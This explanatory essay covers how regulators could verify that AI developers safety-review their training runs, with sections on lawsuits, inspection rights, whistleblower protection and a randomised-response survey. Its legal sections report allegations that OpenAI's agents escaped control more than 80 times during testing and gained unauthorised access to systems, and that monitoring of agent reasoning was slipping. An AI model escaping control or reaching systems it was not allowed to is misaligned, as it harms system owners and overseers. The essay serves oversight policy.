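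The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI allegedly refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, a kind of claim that a compliance rate would help to test.

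According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, NPR reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the number doesn't mean anyone has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

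The figure also doesn't include the number of tests, so it can't be converted into a rate. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but 0.008% in a million. The total also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control and how thoroughly it looked for such incidents. Because the incidents happened during testing, the figure gives no information about how many training runs had a safety review.

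OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on the allegations, including those about the subpoenas, and no later filing in the case has been reported. OpenAI's lawyers may have withheld material on grounds a judge would accept, such as legal privilege.

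The state's position may improve now that it has sued. In a civil case, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what a company must hand over. This is a slow way to find out how many runs went unreviewed, and a settlement could end the process before anyone outside the case learns the answer.

The penalties are modest if each incident counts once. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would come to $400,000 across the two named defendants. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as one per misled customer, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

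What a state learns also depends on how it words its demands. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include the Hugging Face attack and any other event that month in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to a system. A demand based on that definition should cover a wide range of incidents, but it would miss a training run that skipped its review without causing an incident. To calculate a compliance rate, a state would have to request the cluster's records of every job above a certain number of chip-hours, with each job's start time, configuration and any safety review.

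Florida has asked for a remedy that could make such requests less necessary. Its attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A court that granted such an order could require that the overseer see every run.

### What nuclear and bank inspectors can do

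American regulators of nuclear power and banking can see a company's records without suing. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require plant operators to let its inspectors examine their records, premises and activities. Plants must give resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and met the plant's security and radiation safety rules. Staff may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

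Federal law likewise lets bank examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Another federal law lets a bank show its supervisor legally privileged material without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar protection for AI developers would give them less reason to send regulators heavily redacted answers.

A comparable right for training runs would let inspectors read the run register, the cluster's job records and the safety reviews without first suspecting a violation. They would also need the power to question the people who approved a run. Inspectors could then calculate the rate themselves and compare developers using a single definition of a run. Security would be a serious concern, but nuclear inspectors already work around material that governments guard closely.

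Strong access rights don't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem or act on it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had been at the site throughout. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Nuclear and banking regulators had had decades to train inspectors and agree on standards, whereas an AI inspectorate with the same legal rights would at first have few people able to use them.

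### Legal protection for staff who report

Engineers can report things that no inspector saw, such as a manager's instruction to start a run before the reviewers had finished. Whether they do depends partly on the legal protection they would have afterwards.

SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

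The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the cluster may not qualify, even though they might be the first to notice a job without an approval. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but skipping a review may not break any law if the developer promised reviews only in a blog post. A company that leaves the promise out of its official framework may therefore also weaken the protection for staff who report a broken promise.

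The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to reports of AI Act violations, covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and they can go to the authorities without first reporting internally. If a company penalises someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. Like SB 53, the directive may not protect someone who reports a breach of a purely voluntary policy, because such a breach isn't necessarily a violation of the AI Act.

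The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including staff, report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. Rep. Trahan's office lists no new protection against dismissal for people who make these reports.

Inspectors can make reporting easier by talking to staff in private. Nuclear inspectors may consult workers privately, so a worker can raise a concern without filing a complaint or attracting a manager's attention. Inspectors at an AI developer could interview a random selection of engineers from each run, so that being seen with an inspector would not identify an engineer as the source of a concern.

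Individual reports give investigators excellent leads, but they are a poor measure of how often training runs go unreviewed. Four reports to the attorney general might concern four unreviewed runs or a single run that four people reported. If no one reports a developer, it might have followed every rule, or its staff might be afraid to come forward.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

That fear became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three alleged that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

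Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

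OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in their public letter. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They gave no details of the breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

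Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and privacy is an ordinary reason not to publish the details. But if the researchers' account of the meetings is accurate, their former colleagues don't know which conversations with METR broke the rules. A cautious employee might then say less to any assessor, even if OpenAI's decision was fair. The researchers similarly warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect. California's complaint separately accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but that claim is also untested.

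One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. A researcher who told METR about an unreviewed run could therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general. Until lawmakers change this, an assessment agreement could let employees answer an assessor's questions about safety and commit the company not to treat an answer as a leak if the assessor is bound to keep it confidential. The agreement should also specify who decides whether an employee has disclosed too much if the company objects.

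### Asking staff a question without learning their answers

A survey can reach people who would never file a report, but employees may not believe it is anonymous. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method in which nobody can tell what an individual's answer means. An outside organisation could use it to ask a developer's staff, "In the past year, did you know of a covered training run that started without a valid safety review?"

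Each person privately tosses two coins before answering. Anyone who gets two heads gives the opposite of the true answer, and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" may therefore come from someone who knew of such a run or from someone who didn't but got two heads. Employees should use real coins, because they have no reason to trust a random number from the company's software.

Let p be the probability of a truthful answer, here 0.75. Then

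share answering "yes" = p × true share + (1 − p) × (1 − true share),

which gives

true share = (share answering "yes" + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1).

If 400 employees answer and 30% say "yes", the estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for imperfect tests, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.75. Here the surveyor chooses these values instead of having to estimate them.

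The price of the added privacy is precision. The standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) ÷ 0.5 = 4.6 percentage points,

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. If the same 400 people had answered a direct question honestly and 10% had said "yes", the interval would have been about 7% to 13%. Randomised response is therefore worthwhile only if a direct question would lead many people to lie or refuse.

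The privacy is also incomplete. In this example, 25% of employees who said "yes" knew of an unreviewed run, compared with about 4% of those who said "no". A suspicious manager who saw the individual answers would learn a little from them, so the surveyor should keep them from the company. Setting p closer to one half would protect people better, but at 0.6 the interval around an estimate of 10% would extend about 24 points in either direction, making the survey nearly useless.

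The result is also sensitive to people who ignore the coins. Some innocent employees will dislike saying "yes" even when the rules tell them to. If a random tenth of the staff always said "no", the share of "yes" answers would fall from 30% to 27%, and the estimate would drop from 10% to 4%. The surveyor could include a question with a known answer to find out how many people follow the instructions.

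Even a perfect survey would measure the share of staff who knew of an unreviewed run, not the share of runs that lacked a review. If 10% of 400 employees report knowing of one, those 40 people might all have worked on one large run, or on four runs with teams of ten. For the hypothetical developer with 40 covered runs, 2.5% of runs would have lacked a review in the first case and 10% in the second. Large teams count more heavily than small ones, and an engineer who heard a rumour may count as much as the person who started the run. Some of the 40 might also be wrong about which runs needed a review.

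The survey is more useful as a check on other evidence. If a developer reports that every run had a valid review, but the survey estimates that 30% of staff knew of an exception, with a confidence interval well above zero, a regulator has good grounds to demand the job records. An estimate close to zero would be weaker evidence, because a very small team can start an unreviewed run without telling anyone.
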